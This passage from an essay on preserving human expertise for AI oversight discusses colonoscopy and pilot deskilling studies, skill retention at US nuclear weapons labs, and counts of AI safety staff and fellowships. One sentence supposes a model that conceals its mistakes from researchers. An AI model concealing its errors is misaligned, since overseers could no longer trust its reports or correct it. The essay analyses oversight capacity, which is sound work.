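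The minority who would accept such work could still be enough, since oversight needs far fewer people than research does, but employers would have to be able to recognise them. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments hire and train through talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, rather than treat papers as decisive. Because candidates take oral examinations without AI, these would reward a doctoral student who avoided AI in order to learn.

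They would also need salaries. In October the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic that will pay for workshops and for checking AI-generated results, among other things. One academic calculated that the whole sum would support only a few dozen postdocs for two years.

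## Endoscopists and airline pilots: keeping a skill that machines now exercise

People who find work checking AI have to keep the skill that qualified them for it. A tutor may help someone become an expert, but experts can lose a skill if a machine does the work that kept them in practice. Doctors who perform colonoscopies and airline pilots both share their work with machines, and researchers have tested how well each group performs with the machine switched off. Pilots also have to pass regular checks, so their profession shows what it takes to protect a skill by law.

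### Detection rates at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI software can mark anything in the camera's video that looks like a growth.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A trial at the clinics switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients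 (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

The trial randomised which days had AI, but it did not randomise patients between the autumn and the winter, so any other change around the new year could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Rushed doctors might well miss more, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. But the study left out screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have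 risen much less than these figures suggest.

A change in the patients is at least as plausible. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The share of men rose, which should have pushed the detection rate up. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and whether a patient was over 60, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI arrived. But they could not adjust for everything, because they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been sent for the examination.

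The examinations done with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a slightly lower share than they had found unaided in the autumn. In 20 earlier trials, AI had raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points, so if the doctors were as good as before and their patients were similar, the rate should have been about 36%. Either the doctors had become less careful even with AI, or the winter's patients had fewer adenomas.

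Much of the fall also came from a few people. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

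If AI did cause the fall, it more likely reduced the doctors' attention than their knowledge. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and kept examining patients throughout, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. A loss of attention would need a different remedy from a loss of knowledge.

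### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), found no such loss. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure, which doesn't require a laboratory report, was the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Among the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The result is uncertain enough to allow for a modest loss, but not for one as large as the Polish estimate.

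The seven less experienced doctors' polyp detection improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Once it was gone, they did not do noticeably better than at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a doctor whose software breaks down for good, but it would be less reassuring for overseers, who keep working with the AI.

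A Japanese study is closer to their situation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors worked in both kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others. In the 2,356 examinations without AI that the researchers analysed, the doctors' detection rate did not decline over time. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) puts the number of doctors at 53 and reports that those who started with high rates kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues note that three years of ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

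Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that in the same data doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggested that the software might draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the groups had probably differed in ways nobody measured. They also accepted that the research on deskilling is too varied for firm conclusions.

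The Polish result is much better known than its evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, searched for direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians and found only the Polish study. The six-point fall in that study probably overstates AI's effect on experienced endoscopists, which could be close to zero.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and removed their automatic systems a few at a time. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

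The pilots still mostly held their course and altitude when flying by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the main aids off. They had more trouble with speed. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, pilots in one of the two hand-flown conditions missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots had far more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. The researchers took away the flight computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all 16 had learned to do in training but none still practised. Only one completed the arrival, approach and climb-out without a significant error. Seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles where they should give up the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

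The researchers also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not identify the fault. When one altimeter began to lag, five pilots never checked the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Only nine of the 16 diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. An overseer of AI also needs to be able to diagnose a fault after noticing that something is wrong.

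Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they did the navigating themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skill of doing it themselves, though some pilots may be less attentive with or without automation.

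The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it didn't measure how good they used to be. In an older experiment, from 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations got worse. Hand-eye skills may hold up less well than Casner's results suggest, though, because he counted only large errors. In a 2010 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots flew manoeuvres on basic instruments, and their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the official standard was 4.

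### Licences, checks and rules on recent practice

American rules on recent practice follow the same division between skills. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments, which takes more mental work, after only six months.

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) describes the stricter requirements that airline pilots face. A United Nations agency writes international licensing standards, and countries put them into national law. In the United States, airline pilots take a yearly proficiency check that includes a simulator session, and an examiner also watches them on ordinary flights. European pilots must pass a check every 12 months to renew their qualification for each type of aircraft. Since 2019, US and European airlines have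 also had to train pilots to recover an aircraft from a dangerous position.

These checks only partly test unaided skill. No rule requires pilots to fly by hand at set intervals between checks, and examiners usually see only short stretches of hand flying within a longer exercise. Leonidov says the emphasis is often on managing the automation properly. A pilot can therefore pass every year with little hand-flying practice between checks.

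### How often pilots fly by hand

The US Transportation Department's inspector general examined how well the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) protected these skills. In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), the auditors concluded that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Senior officials guessed that automation did the flying 90% of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed their own data.

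Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. None of the nine specified how much time new pilots should spend on manual flying in the simulator. The checks were also a weak test of hand flying. One pilot who conducted them for the FAA said that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the risk of making a mistake while being graded.

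The Office of Inspector General asked the FAA for ways to measure how well pilots monitor automation and standards for judging whether they get enough manual training. The FAA agreed to describe a monitoring pilot's duties but not to base training on measurements. For manual flying, it pointed to a rule it had issued in 2013, which gave airlines until 2019 to add several exercises to their training. These include hand-flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery, and the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the failure that had led nearly all of Casner's pilots to set off the stall warning. The auditors replied that the FAA had not shown this would be enough, and left both requests open. In 2017 the FAA also recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as they safely could.

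Airlines can decide whether to follow a recommendation. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, only 36% of pilots said their employer's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. FLYING's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* describes how the American pilots' union has since campaigned for regular hand flying throughout a pilot's career.

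Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of training managers and chief pilots at more than 20 airlines worldwide, which the consultant Sunjoo Advani presented that year. About 30% admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. All the European airlines claimed to know and said that their pilots practised both in simulators and on real flights, but Advani doubted some of the answers. The survey was small, and managers were assessing their own companies.

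The comments help explain why pilots don't practise more. Airlines record data from every flight, and pilots who fly by hand worry that a small deviation in the data will make them look bad. Less experienced pilots practise least, although they probably need it most. Advani's team separately analysed flight data from one airline outside Europe and found that 25% to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Advani planned a completely anonymous survey for 2026, which might draw franker answers.

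### Who pays, and what happens to someone who fails

Despite these gaps, pilots have much more protection than endoscopists. The law requires airlines to provide the checks and the training, so none can save money by dropping both while its rivals keep paying. This solves part of the problem that makes firms reluctant to train junior lawyers. The Polish doctors, by contrast, had days without AI only because it was switched off for a research trial, and a clinic outside a trial has little reason to switch it off.

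Having doctors practise without AI may put patients at risk. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill. Suppose a doctor performs 500 colonoscopies a year and does 50 of them without AI to stay in practice. If AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points, as in the earlier trials, about four of those 50 patients will go home with adenomas that it would have helped to find. Many of these would be small and harmless, but the patients would bear the risk. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day, with a colleague watching and the autopilot ready, puts passengers at much less risk. If experienced doctors gain nothing from AI, as in Norway, practising without it would add no risk for their patients.

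The consequences of failing also differ. A European pilot who fails the yearly check can't renew the qualification to fly that aircraft, and American airlines have to track the retraining of pilots who fail theirs. Endoscopists have a recommended detection rate, but Budzyń and colleagues cite a large trial in which around a quarter of the endoscopists examining patients fell short of it.

Endoscopy has better records of everyday work than aviation. Norway's national register holds results from ordinary colonoscopies, while the FAA couldn't say how often pilots flew manually. But a doctor's detection rate with AI is a poor measure of what the doctor could do alone, and measuring the unaided rate takes a lot of patients. If a doctor's true rate is 28%, the result from 100 unaided examinations will typically be off by four or five points by chance, so a fall as large as the Polish one could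 easily go unnoticed in a single doctor.

### Practice that a tutor can't provide

A good AI tutor could still help both professions. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that simulators on ordinary computers can maintain the mental skills that pilots lose first. The pilots in the experiment who had practised puzzling readings at work did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. A tutor could improve on this by inventing a new instrument failure for every session. An endoscopist could mark the growths in recorded examinations and have the tutor point out any they missed.

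But the Polish doctors had little left to learn about adenomas. If they did get worse, they needed practice at looking carefully throughout a working day in which roughly three patients in four had no adenoma. A tutoring session is a poor substitute for that, because the learner knows that there is something to find and that nobody will be hurt if they miss it. Advani makes a similar point about flight simulators, which build basic skills but are forgiving. Real flights add fatigue, weather, other traffic and surprise, and they give pilots a confidence that is hard to get otherwise.

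Practice on real cases also needs an employer's permission. Someone has to schedule the time, switch the machine off, accept that the work may be slower or slightly worse, and take responsibility for mistakes. Airline pilots already know how to fly by hand and have an aircraft to do it in, but many don't, because company policy discourages it or they fear how their flight data will look. A free tutor doesn't change the policy or remove the fear.

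Skills are easier to protect in some kinds of work. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then look at the AI's result, so every case provides practice and the patient still benefits from the software. The dermatology researchers recommended this order, but it is much harder to arrange in a colonoscopy, where the doctor must find and remove growths while the camera is still inside the patient.

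## American nuclear weapons laboratories without explosive tests

The United States stopped exploding nuclear weapons to test them in 1992. Since then, the scientists who vouch for the weapons have been unable to practise on real tests, whereas an endoscopist can still practise without AI if the clinic switches it off. The scientists must still tell the government every year whether the weapons would work, though fewer and fewer of them have ever seen one tested. For more than thirty years, the government has paid to keep a small group of people able to make that judgment.

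### Experience that retires with its owners

Two of the government's three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, design the nuclear part of each weapon. The third, Sandia, designs the other parts. Until 1992, designers could check their predictions of what a weapon would do by exploding it. A test was in some sense the ultimate "peer review", according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Today's designers work from the records of old tests, computer simulations, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

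The test records will last, but the people who took part in the tests are retiring. Someone who was 25 when testing stopped is now about 59. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 10,200 nuclear weapons workers had critical skills. About 37% of them were older than 51, and the average retirement age was 60. In 2015 the National Academies committee warned that the two design laboratories would have no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons "in the next decade or so".

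Bainbridge worried about the operators who would follow those who had once run a plant by hand. The weapons laboratories have now almost reached that generation. An airline can check whether a young pilot can fly without automation, but the laboratories can check a young designer's predictions only against old nuclear tests whose results are already on file.

Congress saw the danger early and ordered a plan for recruiting and keeping experts. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) drew up the plan. Two years later, a panel chaired by John Foster (2001) reviewed the state of the weapons for Congress and still reported "deep morale and personnel problems".

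Explosive tests seemed as if they might return in autumn 2025, when President Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, in many ways without a nuclear explosion, and that later statements by senior officials did not clarify what he meant. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and that those countries would then have a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge.

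The moratorium was still in place in July 2026, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September, but described it as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects it with allegations that China is testing in secret.

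### Rival laboratories as reviewers

During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design new weapons. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, mainly because they could settle questions by testing. Since 1992 they have relied much more on review. In the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, for example, separate teams work on the same problems with different methods and compare results. Each laboratory has kept its own ability to design weapons, so the reviewers know how to do the work they are judging. Keeping two teams costs more than keeping one, but the National Academies committee thought the benefits were likely to outweigh the expense.

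The laboratory directors also sign a formal judgment on the weapons every year, which gives them a strong personal reason to hear about problems first. This may be why the directors of the two design laboratories helped set up the independent assessments, and why directors regularly ask for reviews that no rule requires.

Much of the benefit of a review may come from preparing for it. Designers who expect a rival to question them recalculate everything. Most of their mistakes are subtle, and the committee thought the designers were more likely than the reviewers to notice them. If an AI system did the calculations and prepared the presentation, the presenters would lose much of that benefit.

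The committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear examples. This is weaker evidence that peer review works than it may seem, because the laboratories no longer run the explosive tests that would expose a missed problem. Reviews had also rarely led to major changes in direction, which the committee attributed partly to the quality of the original work. It warned that a review group of only insiders may be too close to a system to see its weaknesses. For most of their reviews, the two design laboratories had no written guidance on who should take part or how to respond to the findings.

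Reviewers can also be overruled even when they are right. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes the refurbishment of the ageing B61 bomb. Some tests of the refurbished design went badly, and both Livermore's reviewers and the Air Force recommended delaying production for more tests. NNSA went ahead with production to keep to its schedule. It later agreed to extra tests, but planned to finish them only after all the refurbished bombs were back in the stockpile.

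The Air Force had an officer whose job was to follow NNSA's daily work on the bomb, but Air Force officials told GAO that he lacked the technical and managerial expertise to do it. The Air Force did not object to the missing tests until NNSA was preparing for full production. Livermore's reviewers had the expertise but could not stop production.

### Training people who can't learn the subject elsewhere

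No university teaches weapon design, because much of the knowledge is secret. A new design physicist takes five to ten years to become truly productive, according to a physicist quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). The laboratory runs its own equivalent of a graduate programme, in which 10 to 15 employees study for up to 20 hours a week over three years. At 48 weeks a year, that could come to nearly 2,900 hours each, compared with about eight and a half hours for the average learner in Harvard and MIT's free courses.

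Los Alamos also records interviews with experienced staff, many of them close to retirement, and has made more than 100 videos in eight years. Ron Cosimi, who used to direct nuclear tests, regrets that nobody did this earlier. He says knowledge went "from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone".

Some of the laboratory's newer tools do part of what an AI tutor might do. A chatbot called Terrier answers questions with results from more than two million internal documents. The laboratory has also put the essential material for engineers joining the team developing a new warhead, the W93, into an online package, which it estimates saves each of them 55 hours of searching. That is useful, but it is less than two working weeks, and training a design physicist takes years.

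Newcomers also need practice at designing weapons, which is harder to provide. The laboratories have run design studies, in which staff work out a new weapon by analysis and computer modelling. In one study, teams from Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design a proposed replacement warhead. The competition motivated the designers and produced original ideas. But the teams had no chance to criticise each other's work before NNSA and the likely users saw it, and the National Academies committee found that this had left deep resentment. No one built a prototype of the winning design, so its designers never found out whether it was practical.

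Senior staff from both laboratories told the committee that paper studies alone were not enough to maintain designers' skills. The committee recommended regular competitions in which teams would practise by building a prototype and testing it without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would never enter service. Since then, designers have also had more real work. Los Alamos calls the W93 the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years, and NNSA is running five modernisation programmes at once.

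The laboratories' large machines help with recruitment as well as research. The committee believed that the best way to attract good scientists was to offer them advanced research, exciting work, challenge and reward. Livermore's giant laser was the first to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser had put in, which would appeal to many physicists with no interest in weapons. Los Alamos employed 2,410 students in the 2025 fiscal year, more than a thousand of them graduate students, so many young scientists see such work before choosing a career. But big experiments can give very slow feedback. A Los Alamos team recently took eight years to complete one it had begun in 2017.

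### Fogbank

Skills disappeared from the factories as well as the laboratories. Fogbank is a material used in some American warheads, and its composition and purpose are secret. The Tennessee plant that made it closed in the 1990s. In 2000 NNSA began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, and needed to make Fogbank again. According to GAO, the agency had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

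NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to relearn the process, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA interrupted the work at the pilot plant to spend the money on other weapons. It also dropped the substitute at first, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

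In March 2007 staff discovered problems with the final batches. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year later than planned, and the difficulties with Fogbank cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to developing the substitute. The other $24 million kept an assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

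In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied ever losing the recipe for FOGBANK but said that retirements had complicated restarting production. The Center itself argued that GAO's audit showed terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise.

GAO's account supports part of each explanation. NNSA would have had much less to relearn if the experienced staff had stayed. But NNSA knew from the start that they had gone, and the year lost in opening the new plant almost exactly matches the warhead's one-year delay. An employer can therefore recognise that it lacks expertise, plan to rebuild that expertise, and still fail because other work seems more urgent each year.

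Staff were at least able to reconstruct the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos journal quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*. NNSA says it has made Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The $69 million was about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost. Better records would probably have reduced that $69 million cost. Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant in Colorado, documented its processes in detail, and Los Alamos still uses those documents.

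Relearning how to judge a weapon would be harder than relearning how to make a material. NNSA could check whether a batch of Fogbank met its design requirements, but without explosive tests, a designer who has misjudged how a warhead would perform may never find out.

### Plans for buildings and plans for people

NNSA's workforce planning is still weak. Since 2022, the law has required the agency to tell Congress about risks to its industrial base, which includes its workforce, how it ranks those risks, and what it needs to reduce them. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) found that the agency's annual plan discussed some key risks in limited detail and identified none of them as a priority. The plan also listed no additional resources, although officials said more would be useful.

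GAO's July 2026 audit found more progress on buildings. In 2022 the laboratories' main experimental facilities were 20 years old on average. In 2024 NNSA listed 46 investments in scientific and engineering facilities for the period to 2045 and rated 33 as highly important. Seven had cost estimates in the 2026 budget request, totaling $6.7 billion to $9.6 billion.

The planners had also asked each site how much extra it would need for scientific and technical staff. The estimates totalled $1.2 billion a year for 20 years, which GAO reports was more than NNSA had expected to spend on extra staff, equipment and facilities combined. Officials considered the figures unreliable, and GAO found that the laboratories had interpreted the question in different ways, but NNSA did not ask again. To meet a deadline for publishing its facility plans, it left the staff costs out, and at the time of the audit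 it did not intend to analyse them further.

NNSA has since promised to complete a workforce analysis by the end of 2027 and to set up a process for updating its facility plans by the end of 2026. GAO's last update still listed both recommendations as open. If NNSA meets the 2027 deadline, it will have a full estimate of these experts' cost, 35 years after testing stopped.

### What AI oversight could copy

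The laboratories hire a few people, pay them to study for years and give them work that matters, rather than waiting for enough people to teach themselves. An organisation that needed AI overseers could do the same, and the small classes at Los Alamos suggest that it would not have to train very many. This supports the optimists' point about small numbers, but not the idea that cheap teaching is enough. NNSA's sites employ about 59,000 contractor staff. Many of them make or maintain weapons and play no part in training designers, but designers need machines, prototypes and experiments to practise on, and other people have to build and run these.

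Oversight of AI would also benefit from reviewers who could have done the work themselves and a named person who must sign off. Los Alamos and Livermore use different methods so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. Teams checking an AI system would need similar care to stay independent, because two teams that relied on the same AI model could make the same mistakes while appearing to confirm each other's findings.

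The way the laboratories keep people would be harder to copy for AI oversight. Secret knowledge of weapon design is worth little to other employers, so a laboratory can spend years training someone without worrying much that a rival will hire them. But an AI overseer's skills are valuable to the companies building the systems, which may pay more for help with building than with checking. The government also funds both Los Alamos and Livermore, so it can tell them to review each other's work. Competing AI companies have no common owner and have commercial reasons to hide their work from each other.

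Weapons also change slowly. NNSA was testing the B61 in the 2000s against requirements written in the 1960s, and test results from before 1992 still help designers judge the weapons in service. Someone who spends ten years studying these weapons can use that knowledge for the rest of their career. An overseer who spent ten years studying today's AI models would probably find that much of the detail was out of date, so it would be safer to learn general skills such as designing tests and weighing evidence.

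AI overseers can get far more feedback than weapons designers because they can run most systems thousands of times and see what happens. Their situation is most like the laboratories' when a full test would be too dangerous. For example, nobody can safely test how an AI system would run a power grid by giving it control of one. Overseers would have to judge from simulations and partial tests, and they might never learn whether a system they rejected would have been safe.

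A free AI tutor can give the weapons laboratories only limited help, because it can't teach classified material to the public. Much AI research is published, so a tutor could teach a future AI overseer more before they were hired than it could teach a future weapons scientist. To learn the rest, the overseer would need access to AI companies' unpublished models and methods, and an employer willing to let them practise on real models.

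## The people who oversee AI in 2026

AI companies are the employers best placed to let overseers practise on unpublished models, and governments have begun pressing them to hire. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that by the end of the month they would set up internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and hire outside auditors, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment sets no minimum size for the teams. The companies also promise that by 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review their compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors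 to 'monitor model safety'*).

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. To use these powers well, the Commission needs staff who can tell whether a company's account of its own model is true.

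Two articles of the EU's AI Act extend the demand far beyond AI companies. Article 4, which took effect on 2 February 2025, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to make sure their staff understand them well enough. Article 14, as Gaube and colleagues note, requires people to oversee high-risk systems, including many used in medicine and hiring. Organisations using such systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, so much of this demand may not arrive until then. The same proposal would have moved the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to governments.

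### Counting the specialists

The doctors and recruiters who oversee AI as part of another job are hard to count, because no job title identifies them. People who work full time on AI safety are easier to count. The most detailed public tally, from September 2025, gives about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler searched the web for organisations in the field, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's full-time staff after visiting its website.

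Few of them worked for governments or auditors. In the tally, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 75 people, the European AI Office had 50 and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 10. METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test AI companies' models, together had about 50. These two groups could not easily serve six of the largest AI companies at once, though other firms could also take on audits. The tally did not include Nvidia or SpaceX.

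These figures are rough. A researcher at one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the tally. A researcher at a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there did relevant work. The tally also left out many Chinese groups and anyone who works on safety at an organisation that doesn't describe itself as working on safety.

BlueDot, a non-profit that runs free courses on AI safety, uses a higher figure. In October 2026 its head, Dewi Erwan, said that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on making AI go well. This category is looser, and the figure is probably a guess. BlueDot believes the field needs 100,000 people by 2030. To reach that from 2,500, the field would have to multiply by about two and a half every year, whereas technical staff in the September tally were growing by 21% a year.

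Even 100,000 people would be only about one in 80,000 of the world's population, which fits the optimists' point about small shares. But many of the people already counted are not overseers in the full sense. A university researcher may discover that a model conceals its mistakes but have no way to get it corrected, while an engineer on a company's safety team may be able to delay the model's release.

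Many more people build AI than oversee it, though no one has counted both groups in the same way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a machine-learning classifier to identify about 1.6 million US advertisements, posted between January 2010 and February 2026, for jobs that directly involve developing AI systems. One person may have filled several of those jobs over the sixteen years, so the figure is not a count of people. Still, people skilled enough to check AI systems have many other jobs open to them.

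### A fellowship with 2,203 applicants

Many people enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to do research under an experienced mentor. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is one of the best known and publishes unusually detailed records. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer 2026 programme.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
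| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Went on to apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

Most people who leave the MATS selection process are turned away by the organisers, whereas the low completion rate on edX came from people who stopped. MATS mentors ranked 63 applicants who went on a waiting list instead of being offered a place, and admitting them would have expanded MATS by half. The post *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

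Fellows admitted to MATS receive something close to private tuition, with roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each group. The 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and offered a $15,000 stipend, housing, a research manager and $12,000 of computing, according to MATS. About three quarters of fellows then continue for a further six to twelve months with funding, according to its information for applicants. MATS had trained more than 527 researchers by August 2026, according to its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*.

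MATS says that about 80% of its former fellows now work directly on AI safety or security. That rate is remarkably high compared with any free course, but it doesn't measure how much the programme contributed, because people chosen over 16 other applicants might well have entered the field anyway.

Of the 123 former fellows who chose to reply to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common single answer, but the CV, connections and reference together received 75 mentions, and an AI tutor can't provide any of those three.

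Chance also plays a part in choosing fellows. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three successive groups of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors later rated them. Coding skill may still matter, since mentors could rate only the people who were admitted, and they were probably all fairly good at coding. The findings do suggest that many of the 2,077 people who received no offer in 2026 would have done as well as some who received one.

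### Free courses in the same subject

Anyone can study the same subject for free through BlueDot, whose courses range from a two-hour introduction with no prerequisites to a project course for programmers. BlueDot has trained more than 7,000 people in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, and reports that hundreds of them now work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. That may be as many people as MATS has placed, but it is a much smaller share of those taught.

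Among the 342 participants in a 2022 AI alignment course, the share working on AI safety rose from 5% before the course to 37% afterward. About 105 people had moved into the field, but only around 20 of those moves were likely due to the course. The other 85 or so people would apparently have moved anyway, though the course may have helped them do so sooner. Twenty additional people is still a good result for one course in a field of about a thousand.

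These courses also depend on people to run them. The organisers of the Better Futures Fellowship have run AI safety courses 11 times, for more than 1,000 participants out of 2,361 applicants. They have trained 173 facilitators, and their new course puts people in groups of four to eight with a facilitator and asks everyone to publish a project. The organisers chose the participants, set the hours and had someone present to guide them, much as the more successful school programmes did. BlueDot, which has more experience of free teaching in this subject than almost anyone, says that "training alone isn't enough", and it also gives grants to people changing careers and helps them find jobs.

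### What is in short supply

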